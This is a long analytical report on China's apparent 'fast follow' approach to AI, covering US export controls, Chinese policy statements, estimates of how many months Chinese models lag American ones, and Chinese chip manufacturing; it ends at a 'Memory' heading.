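# China's "fast follow" strategy in artificial intelligence: chips, smuggling, espionage and deployment

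## What fast following means, and whether China has chosen it

A "fast follow" strategy in technology means letting a rival make the advances, reproducing them soon afterwards at lower cost, and competing on use rather than on being first. American officials, analysts and journalists now apply the phrase to China's position in artificial intelligence. The strongest AI models come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of the industry runs on chips from a fourth, Nvidia. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release models of similar ability some months later, often free of charge. China also has the world's largest manufacturing sector in which to use them.

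The phrase is not an insult in business. In the Fortune article *China Launches an AI Comeback*, Gordon (2025) treated DeepSeek as evidence that "fast followers" can still win a business race. Xu Qiyuan and Wang Yaqiang drew a parallel with the internet in the Taipei Times (2025). They wrote that American firms dominated the "zero to one" phase of the 1990s, when inventions moved from laboratory to market, while China began as a follower and gained later through scale.

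Applied to a whole country and to AI, the phrase packs together three claims:

- China trails the United States in compute, the computing power that trains AI models and runs them.
- Chinese developers keep the lag short all the same. (The lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level of ability and a follower's model reaching it.) Some of their means are lawful, such as efficient design, home-made chips and licensed imports. Others, such as smuggling and the theft of trade secrets, are crimes under American law.
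- China then gains more than its rival from deployment, meaning the use of AI in factories, offices, robots and armed forces.

Hardly anyone disputes that China trails in compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, cites an analysis by which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. There is a similar gap in investment. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

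The arguments about the lag and about deployment are separate. A person can believe that Chinese models are a few months behind and still doubt that China will get more out of them. The claim about deployment matters most to the idea of fast following, because without it a fast follower is just in second place.

### Compute, chips and models

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training means finding good values for those numbers. A computer works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next piece, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly.

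A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a model as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and a well-run laboratory might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would finish the training in about 17 days, while a thousand would need almost six months. A laboratory short of chips must wait longer, train a smaller model or find a method that needs less computation. It can also do fewer of the trial runs that researchers use to discover such methods.

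Running a finished model takes compute too. The same rule of thumb gives about two operations per parameter for each token the model produces, so a thousand-token answer from the model above takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second of one H100's time. A billion such answers a day would use as much compute in a month as the training run did. A country that hopes to win on deployment therefore cannot ignore a chip shortage, since every factory and phone that calls on a model draws on the same supply.

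Analysts add up chips of different strengths by converting them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one H100, so a chip that calculates twice as fast counts as two. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about one, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies US competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The unit is useful but rather crude, because it leaves out how quickly memory can supply data to the chip, how well thousands of chips work together and how good the software is, all of which affect what a laboratory can do with its hardware.

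A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a Chinese model that equals last year's best American one is behind the current frontier. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, so anyone can download, adapt and run it on their own machines. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, Chan pointed out, while American companies mostly keep their best weights secret and sell access.

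### The American controls

Part of the gap in compute is American policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an arm of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls: rules that require a government licence, often refused, before anyone may send certain chips and chipmaking tools to China. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. It had also worked with the Dutch government to keep the newest machines for printing circuits, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. The main steps on AI chips came later:

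- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the rules and catches the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers.
- April 2025: Washington bans the best chip Nvidia could still lawfully sell in China, as Colville, in *China Chatbot 20*, reported.
- January 2026: BIS drops its presumption of refusal for Nvidia's older H200 chip and starts to consider licences case by case.

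Accounts differ on how strict the export controls are. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a "small yard" of forbidden goods that kept expanding, from chips to equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data). The House committee complained in April 2026 that people wrongly believe the controls are broad. It said that many tools were forbidden only to particular Chinese factories, and that nothing stopped a Chinese firm from renting forbidden chips in Malaysia. Both descriptions are fair, since the list of controlled goods has grown but has had large gaps throughout.

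### Who uses the label

Yusuf Mahmood uses the term most bluntly. He directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. In his testimony to the House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) called China "a fast-following adversary". He argued that China lacks the capital, talent and semiconductors to compete directly, and so must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. He also asked Congress to build up expert AI offices in government to counter Beijing.

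As evidence, Mahmood cited figures from the research group Epoch AI that put Chinese models about seven months behind on average. Mahmood argued that independent innovation is very unlikely to have produced such a steady gap, while distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one) would naturally produce it. This inference seems hasty, because a steady gap would also be expected if Chinese laboratories read the published research, learn from each American release what is possible, and add compute at a similar rate from a lower base. Chan, a witness at the same hearing, called the distillation campaigns serious but denied that they fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognise.

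Mahmood's use of the phrase is also odd, because in the same opening sentence he credits China with "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030". Mahmood therefore seems to use fast following to describe where China is and how it got there, rather than what Beijing wants.

Anthropic made all three claims in its May 2026 paper, though it never used the words "fast follow". It argued that compute is the most important ingredient of AI and China is short of it; that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation; and that China could gain advantages that "overcome an intelligence deficit" if it puts nearly-as-good models to work faster. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims because it competes with Chinese developers for customers, and the tighter controls it recommends would hold them back. It also accuses several of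 them of harvesting the outputs of its own models. This conflict of interest is a reason to check its claims against other people's evidence, but not to dismiss them.

The replies came quickly. In June, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that Anthropic should have called for dialogue and cooperation. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, was just as critical in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He particularly disputed the claim about deployment, arguing that a country with near-equal models won't necessarily be better at adopting them, and that China has been slow to adopt earlier technologies such as cloud computing.

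American technology companies have found the Chinese threat useful before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to senators that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. Companies can also have an interest in selling to China. In May 2025, just after Nvidia lost the right to sell its best remaining chip there, its head, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that China was "not behind" and that its chip market would be worth $50 billion in the future.

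Chan argues that China is running several AI races at once rather than following a leader in a single one. It is trying to make models efficient, get them adopted, and build them into physical things such as cars and robots. In Chan's account, this is because Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, medicine, science and government services, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). Chan's Brookings commentary on the same theme, *China is running multiple AI races*, describes this course as "partly driven by necessity" and partly by government policy.

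This describes Chinese robotics better than "fast follower" does, because there may be no American firm to follow in that field. It fits China's work on efficiency less well. Chan himself told Congress that Chinese laboratories resorted to clever engineering "in an effort to keep pace with American AI labs", which suggests that efficiency is a way of staying close in the old race. Chan and the people who talk of fast following mostly agree on the facts. They differ over how much the frontier matters, which depends more on the future of AI than on China.

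### What Chinese sources want

The best-known evidence that China has chosen to follow is shaky. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*, from May 2025, reported that Tang Jie of Tsinghua University had published an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's leading journal, "advocating China be a fast follower of American innovation" and concentrate on cheaper, quicker applications. The article appeared in the People's Daily on 8 May 2025. Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, noted that Qiushi and the national internet regulator both republished it, which suggests that senior officials approved of it.

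But Tang argued for leading, not following. In *大力推动我国人工智能大模型发展* ("Vigorously promote the development of China's large AI models"), Tang wrote that Chinese models are moving faster from "running alongside" to "leading". Tang conceded that some American models are ahead in general ability, thanks to better algorithms, more compute, deeper networks of talent and a mature commercial market. Tang proposed more original research to build a home-grown body of technology aimed at AGI and to control the entire chain from chip design to the software used in training. Tang wanted China to make the first move in the coming five-year plan. The paper comes closest to The Economist's reading in a long passage on pushing AI deeper into industry and a closing call for models that are nimbler, more economical and more intelligent.

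Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, comes much closer to recommending a fast follow. In a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang argued that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1", or making original breakthroughs, but strong at going "from 1 to 10", or improving a technology, scaling it up and selling it. High-speed rail, 5G, mobile payments and electric cars all followed that path. Huang therefore argued that China should aim for rough parity with the United States instead of trying to crush it. The essay recommended that the government spend less on basic research and instead have state firms and departments buy AI products, which would push companies to improve them. It also advised against trying to make everything in China.

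Huang's essay shows that a Chinese scholar can argue for fast following openly and in detail. But much of the essay is a complaint that current policy puts heavy spending into basic research and aims to make everything at home, both of which are true. That suggests fast following was not already China's strategy when Huang wrote.

Qiushi did eventually publish something like the doctrine. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasp the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"), Yu (2026) pointed out that developers now replace their top models every few weeks instead of every few months. At that pace, Yu wrote, leading Chinese firms can often catch up on key technologies, and even pass their rivals, within one or two cycles. The article also repeats the Party's instruction to seize the "commanding heights" in industrial applications. Yu Xiaohui runs the China Academy of Information and Communications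 Technology, a state research institute, so this is close to an official view. It implies that following is easier when model generations are short and that the reward comes from using AI, though Yu still expects Chinese firms to overtake their rivals.

As proof of why China imports chips, the House committee quoted Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the country's semiconductor industry association, who said that the aim was "to catch up better". That sentence alone describes fast following, but Wei went on to say that catching up leads in time to "running alongside or even taking the lead". Tang uses the same terms, which describe a progression that starts with following.

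### What the government has set as its goal

China's official targets also move from catching up to leading. The New Generation AI Development Plan, published in 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the country to keep pace with the most advanced nations by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies and uses by 2025. By 2030, China was to reach a leading level across theory, technology and application and become the world's main centre of AI innovation. Mahmood's talk of overtaking by 2030 fits that last target. Chan reads the plan mainly as a programme for spreading AI through the economy, and much of it is. But a government content to follow would hardly have set the 2030 target, which came five years before the controls of October 2022.

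Xi Jinping returned to the subject on 25 April 2025, at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's second-highest decision-making body. According to Xinhua's official account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2025), Xi praised China's data, its complete range of industries and its huge market, and called for an emphasis on applications. He also admitted weaknesses in basic theory and core technology, told colleagues to face the gap squarely, and said that gaining the upper hand in AI requires breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. He said China should concentrate its forces on high-end chips and basic software, and build a system of AI hardware and software that it controls itself.

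The Economist and the House committee each read this speech selectively. The Economist stressed the applications and the admitted gap, and concluded that the practical approach reflects a shortage of talent and chips. The House committee stressed the self-controlled system, and concluded that Beijing wants every layer of the technology. Xi asked for both applications and a self-controlled system. Fast following fits his call for applications well enough, but not his call for breakthroughs in basic theory.

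Few of the people building the models seem happy to follow. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has made AGI the company's mission, and Chan names Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as another exception to the practical mood. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state laboratory in Beijing devoted to general AI, warned in 2025 that if China merely takes the American path of ever more computing power, "we will always remain followers". The Shanghai government has offered money for research on designs unlike today's language models, in an effort to get ahead by a different route.

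### Pushed or chosen

Even if Chinese leaders want to lead, American controls cannot be the only reason China is in second place, because it was following before the controls began. By Huang's account, China's strategy from 2012 to 2019 was already to follow closely and put things into practice quickly, using Nvidia's chips and Google's free software. Chinese companies could easily get both at the time, and they followed because the breakthroughs were happening elsewhere. The drive for self-sufficiency also predates the controls. Chan traces it to plans from 2014 that aimed at leadership in every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

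The controls made following harder and changed its form. Chan credits them with shocking Chinese policymakers into putting self-sufficiency in chips first, and with forcing laboratories to be efficient when they might otherwise have bought more hardware. The House committee, which is critical of Beijing, concluded that the constraints had "shaped" China's progress on models without stopping it. The push for deployment looks much more like a free choice. It relies on manufacturing strengths that China would have with or without Nvidia, and a vice-premier was already saying in early 2025 that the country would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

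The closest thing to a test of China's intentions came in 2026, when Washington began to license the H200. Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, Chan wrote. A government that had settled for fast following should have taken every chip on offer. Beijing did let Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance buy, and the House committee cited reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading firms. The committee thinks the American chips keep the best Chinese models competitive while lesser work moves to domestic chips. The evidence suggests that Beijing will accept some delay now to avoid needing American chips later, and that it does not intend to remain a follower.

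## How far behind the best Chinese models are

To measure a lag, an analyst needs each model's release date and its score on a common scale. The lag at date t is t − s, where s is the earliest date on which one of the leader's models scored at least as well as the follower's best model at t.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured the lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

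Neither model had changed in the meantime. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle". If a follower releases a model every T days and is L days behind at each release, its lag climbs from L to L + T and averages L + T/2. With L = 64 and a new model every 90 days, the lag would range from about two months to five, so two careful analysts could disagree by months just because they measured it on different days.

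The leader's score also rises in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the lag a lot. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 on the same index, 14 points below Kimi. Raschka put Ergo 177 days behind the leader, 84 days more than Kimi, because its score matches Claude Fable 5 from June but falls short of Fable 5.1 from September.

The calculation can also measure the lag only at scores that Chinese models have already reached. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on 3 December, and nobody will know China's lag at that level until a Chinese model matches it.

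### Estimates from general tests

Epoch AI, the research group whose figures Mahmood gave to Congress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took seven or eight months to make that improvement, so points convert only roughly to months.

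Mozilla based its own estimate on the work of METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can finish with a 50% success rate, in hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. Open models have been doubling theirs faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the lag would vanish in about eleven months, but two fitted curves are weak evidence for that forecast.

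The American government's estimates are larger. They come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits in the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that writes the export controls. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from exam marking called item response theory, which treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability

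p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. Unlike a plain average, this method counts a hard task as hard no matter which models attempted it. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

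CAISI found a smaller lag, of about six months, for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

### Estimates from cybersecurity

Governments have tested hacking ability more closely than any other skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that these models lagged the frontier by four to seven months. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between two older American models. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Opus 4.6. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for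 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

CAISI and UK AISI then jointly tested a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later. In one test, each model tried to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models managed six and seven.

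The two institutes called these results preliminary and didn't convert them into a lag in months. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so those models showed more hacking ability in the comparison than an ordinary customer would get.

The security company Irregular was more impressed by the speed of the change. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested the model on long hacking scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had solved its first by the summer.

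### Why the estimates disagree

The size of the gap depends largely on the task. When Kimi K3 launched, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The claim had some basis, since Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the testing site Arena at front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites. But Kimi K3 also failed all 41 of its attempts to take over a browser.

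Some tests are now too easy to show a lag. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98% and GPT-5.5 at 99% on problems from Stanford's mathematics tournament. But on PortBench, a test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 42% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. An index with many easy tests will therefore make models look close together. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with this by dividing the history of AI into eras and judging each era by the tests that were hard at the time.

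Percentages have the same weakness. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% by October. Neither figure measures how far behind the models are in time, because a 3% gap might take a week or half a year to close, depending on how quickly scores on those tests are rising.

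Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as models released two months before it, whereas CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. Part of the difference may be innocent, since any company will advertise the tests on which it does well. But a developer can also tune a model to well-known tests, or train it on text that contains the questions, and the score then overstates how well the model handles new problems. CAISI chose its nine tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that aren't public. On one of those two, PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although DeepSeek's figures had shown the two models as equal.

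Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot's claims for Kimi K3 were more modest. Its published results showed the model beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, still thought the model did better on tests than in practice, and noted that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put it exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

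CAISI works for a government that wants to be ahead, so it's fair to ask whether it tested the Chinese models properly, but it seems to have tried. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to rule out errors in its set-up. For the mathematics questions, it gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. For unfamiliar tasks, a lag of six to eight months was probably a better estimate in mid-2026 than the two or three months that public tests suggest.

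Epoch, Mozilla, Raschka and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, so their figures can misstate China's lag. This hardly matters at the end of 2026, because the best open-weight model is Chinese. But in mid-2024 one of the strongest open-weight models was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, only 71 days behind by Raschka's count, so an open-weight lag for that period makes China look closer than it was. Whenever a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, the open-weight lag makes China look further behind than it is. The seven-month average that Mahmood quoted to Congress does compare China with the United States, but it goes back to 2023 and so includes years when Chinese models were much weaker.

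### Unreleased models and the view from Chinese laboratories

All of these lags are measured from the day a model becomes available outside the company that made it. Tang Jie, the Z.ai co-founder and chief scientist who wrote the People's Daily article about moving from "running alongside" to "leading", thinks this understates China's lag. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), Tang said at a Tsinghua University conference in January 2026 that the gap "may in fact be widening", because the United States has many models that it hasn't released.

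When CAISI ran the browser-attack test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 41%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, scored 57%. On this test, counting Mythos Preview as part of the American frontier nearly doubles the Chinese model's gap, from 20 to 36 percentage points.

Keeping a model private makes s later than the date the laboratory actually reached that level. If American companies hold their models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the true lag is two months longer than the published one. Raschka gives the same warning. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the correction, and it may change over time, so a company that starts holding back its best models will appear to be losing its lead.

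Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the same conference that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute. Lin worried more that OpenAI and others put huge resources into the next generation of research, while Chinese companies use most of their compute just to meet daily demand. The speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20%, and one suggested that even this was "highly optimistic".

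Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. Yao thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could well be Chinese, and pointed to electric cars as an industry in which Chinese firms had risen quickly. For that to happen, Yao said, China would have to make better chips, get more businesses to use AI and spend more on basic research. Yao described Chinese researchers as experts at getting the most out of few chips, but said "what's still missing is a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

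These people have reasons to sound gloomy in public, since a laboratory that wants more chips or state support gains little by announcing that it has caught up. Five months later, when Z.ai was selling GLM-5.2, it compared the model to Anthropic's best. But Tang's argument about unreleased models and Lin's about compute deserve more weight than a launch announcement, because both are specific and count against their own companies' products.

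### Widening or narrowing

Comparing one group's number with another's says little about the trend, because the tests differ. It's safer to follow each series separately.

| Series | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at release | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3, July 2026), then 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| Epoch AI, average for open-weight models | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
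| CAISI, overall ability | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | about 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| AISI, cyber skills | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |

The gap narrowed in three of the four series. It widened slightly in Epoch's, but that series ends before Kimi K3. According to Mozilla, the gap on Epoch's index had fallen to five points by 1 September, from an average of eight.

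The apparent improvement in CAISI's evaluations is the least convincing of these. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nearly every test they shared, and slightly lower on PortBench. It was clearly ahead only on a set of hacking puzzles, with 39% against 32%. Between the two evaluations, CAISI also dropped an abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek's model had done badly. The change of tests probably accounts for some of the two months China seemed to gain.

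The evidence from Kimi is stronger. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, expected Kimi K3 to bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek-R1. In Lambert's view, R1 got close because DeepSeek was very quick to adopt a new kind of model that reasons at length before it answers. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, got close by scaling up known ingredients, such as data and architecture, and a company can repeat that if it has the compute.

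More Chinese companies are also near the front. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and rated it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. It also noted the "growing depth" of China's AI sector. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each had the best Chinese model at some point in 2026. When several companies release strong models at different times, the wait for the next one is shorter, so the average lag falls even if no single company gets faster.

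By late November this looked less secure. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One of them attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, and said new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model into 2027. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

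The next day, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, on the technology site Tom's Hardware, that Chinese models may fall behind by "up to nine months". That is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict Raschka's three months. Adding Moonshot's feared six-month delay to Kimi's current lag also gives nine months, though the figure may not have been calculated that way.

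Doubling Moonshot's release interval from six months to twelve would, by the formula above, add three months to its average lag and six to its maximum lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. China's lag would grow by less if DeepSeek or Alibaba released competitive models in between. But the new limits on renting chips also apply to them, so China's lag is more likely to widen than to narrow in early 2027.

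## AI chips made in China

A Chinese laboratory that loses its rented American chips can switch to Chinese ones, but there aren't enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, each several times as powerful. Chinese companies can now attempt every step of production, but they lose a lot of output in the process. Their shortage of memory is worse than their shortage of processors.

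Production begins with a design. A factory prints many copies of it on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A packaging company then mounts the working dies beside stacks of memory. People usually call the result an AI chip. Finally, engineers wire thousands of chips together in a data centre.

### Design

Chinese engineers can design fast AI processors. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren announced the BR100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes it as allegedly the fastest data-centre chip on the market. But Biren needed Taiwan's TSMC to make the chip. Export restrictions prevented that, and the BR100 never went into large-scale production.

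Designers now have to draw chips that Chinese factories can make. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. The newer chip is also slower. By Epoch AI's method, a 950 counts as half an H100, while a 910C counts as about three-quarters. (DeepSeek's own tests put the 910C at 60%, so the House committee was generous in counting it as one.)

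Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, noticed this step backwards in Huawei's published plans. He suggested in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips at home, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips.

### Printing the circuits

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto a coated wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and China can't buy them, so SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres. For the finest layers, SMIC has to split the pattern between several exposures and align each with the last to within a few nanometres.

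Every extra exposure requires more coating, etching and cleaning, which add chances to ruin a die. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers and each exposure spoils 1% of the dies. With one exposure per layer, 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the dies survive, compared with 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% with four. Each wafer also spends four times as long in the machine, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. The real difference in yield, the share of dies that work, appears to be larger. Blablová and Rahman cited reports that SMIC's yield was below 50% for 7-nanometre-class chips, compared with 90% at TSMC.

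Large dies make the problem worse. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of them work. At the same defect density, only 18% of the 910C's dies would work, but 35% of the 950's would. Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer by shrinking the die, which is probably why it accepted a slower chip. Real yields may be better than this, since a designer can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.

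SMIC makes the 950 on its N+3 process, which fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

The number of advanced wafers China can make is uncertain, partly because widely quoted figures were reported without stating whether they were monthly or yearly. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia article, reported a plan to raise output from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* and Asia Business Daily's *Nikkei Asia* both treated the figures as monthly.

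That is almost certainly right. A wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies, and at a 35% yield about 50 of them would work. So 20,000 wafers a year would give a million working dies, less than half of what Huawei needs for the 950 alone. SMIC's starting capacity is still in dispute, though. SemiAnalysis put its advanced capacity at nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, while the bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for a much broader class that includes older 28-nanometre processes.

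Expanding chip production in China depends on foreign machines. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of chipmaking tools from abroad in 2024, according to the House committee, and many of those sales were legal. But a production line needs a complete set of tools, and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that some machines might stand idle this year because the company hadn't yet obtained the equipment that goes with them, Tom's Hardware reported. China also imports about half of its blank 12-inch wafers, according to an estimate in KrASIA's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026*.

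A second Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, has reportedly started 7-nanometre production. In *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, heise online expected output of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would add only a little towards the target of 100,000. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. Epoch doesn't expect China's efforts to build such machines to succeed until after 2030.

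For a time, Huawei avoided SMIC's limits by using dies made by TSMC, whose account implies that it did not know they were for Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese company, placed the orders, but engineers who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B found dies that matched the ones TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had followed the rules. McGuire estimates that Huawei got nearly three million dies this way in 2023 and 2024, while Blablová and Rahman estimate over two million. Three million would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, as many chips as Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

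### Memory

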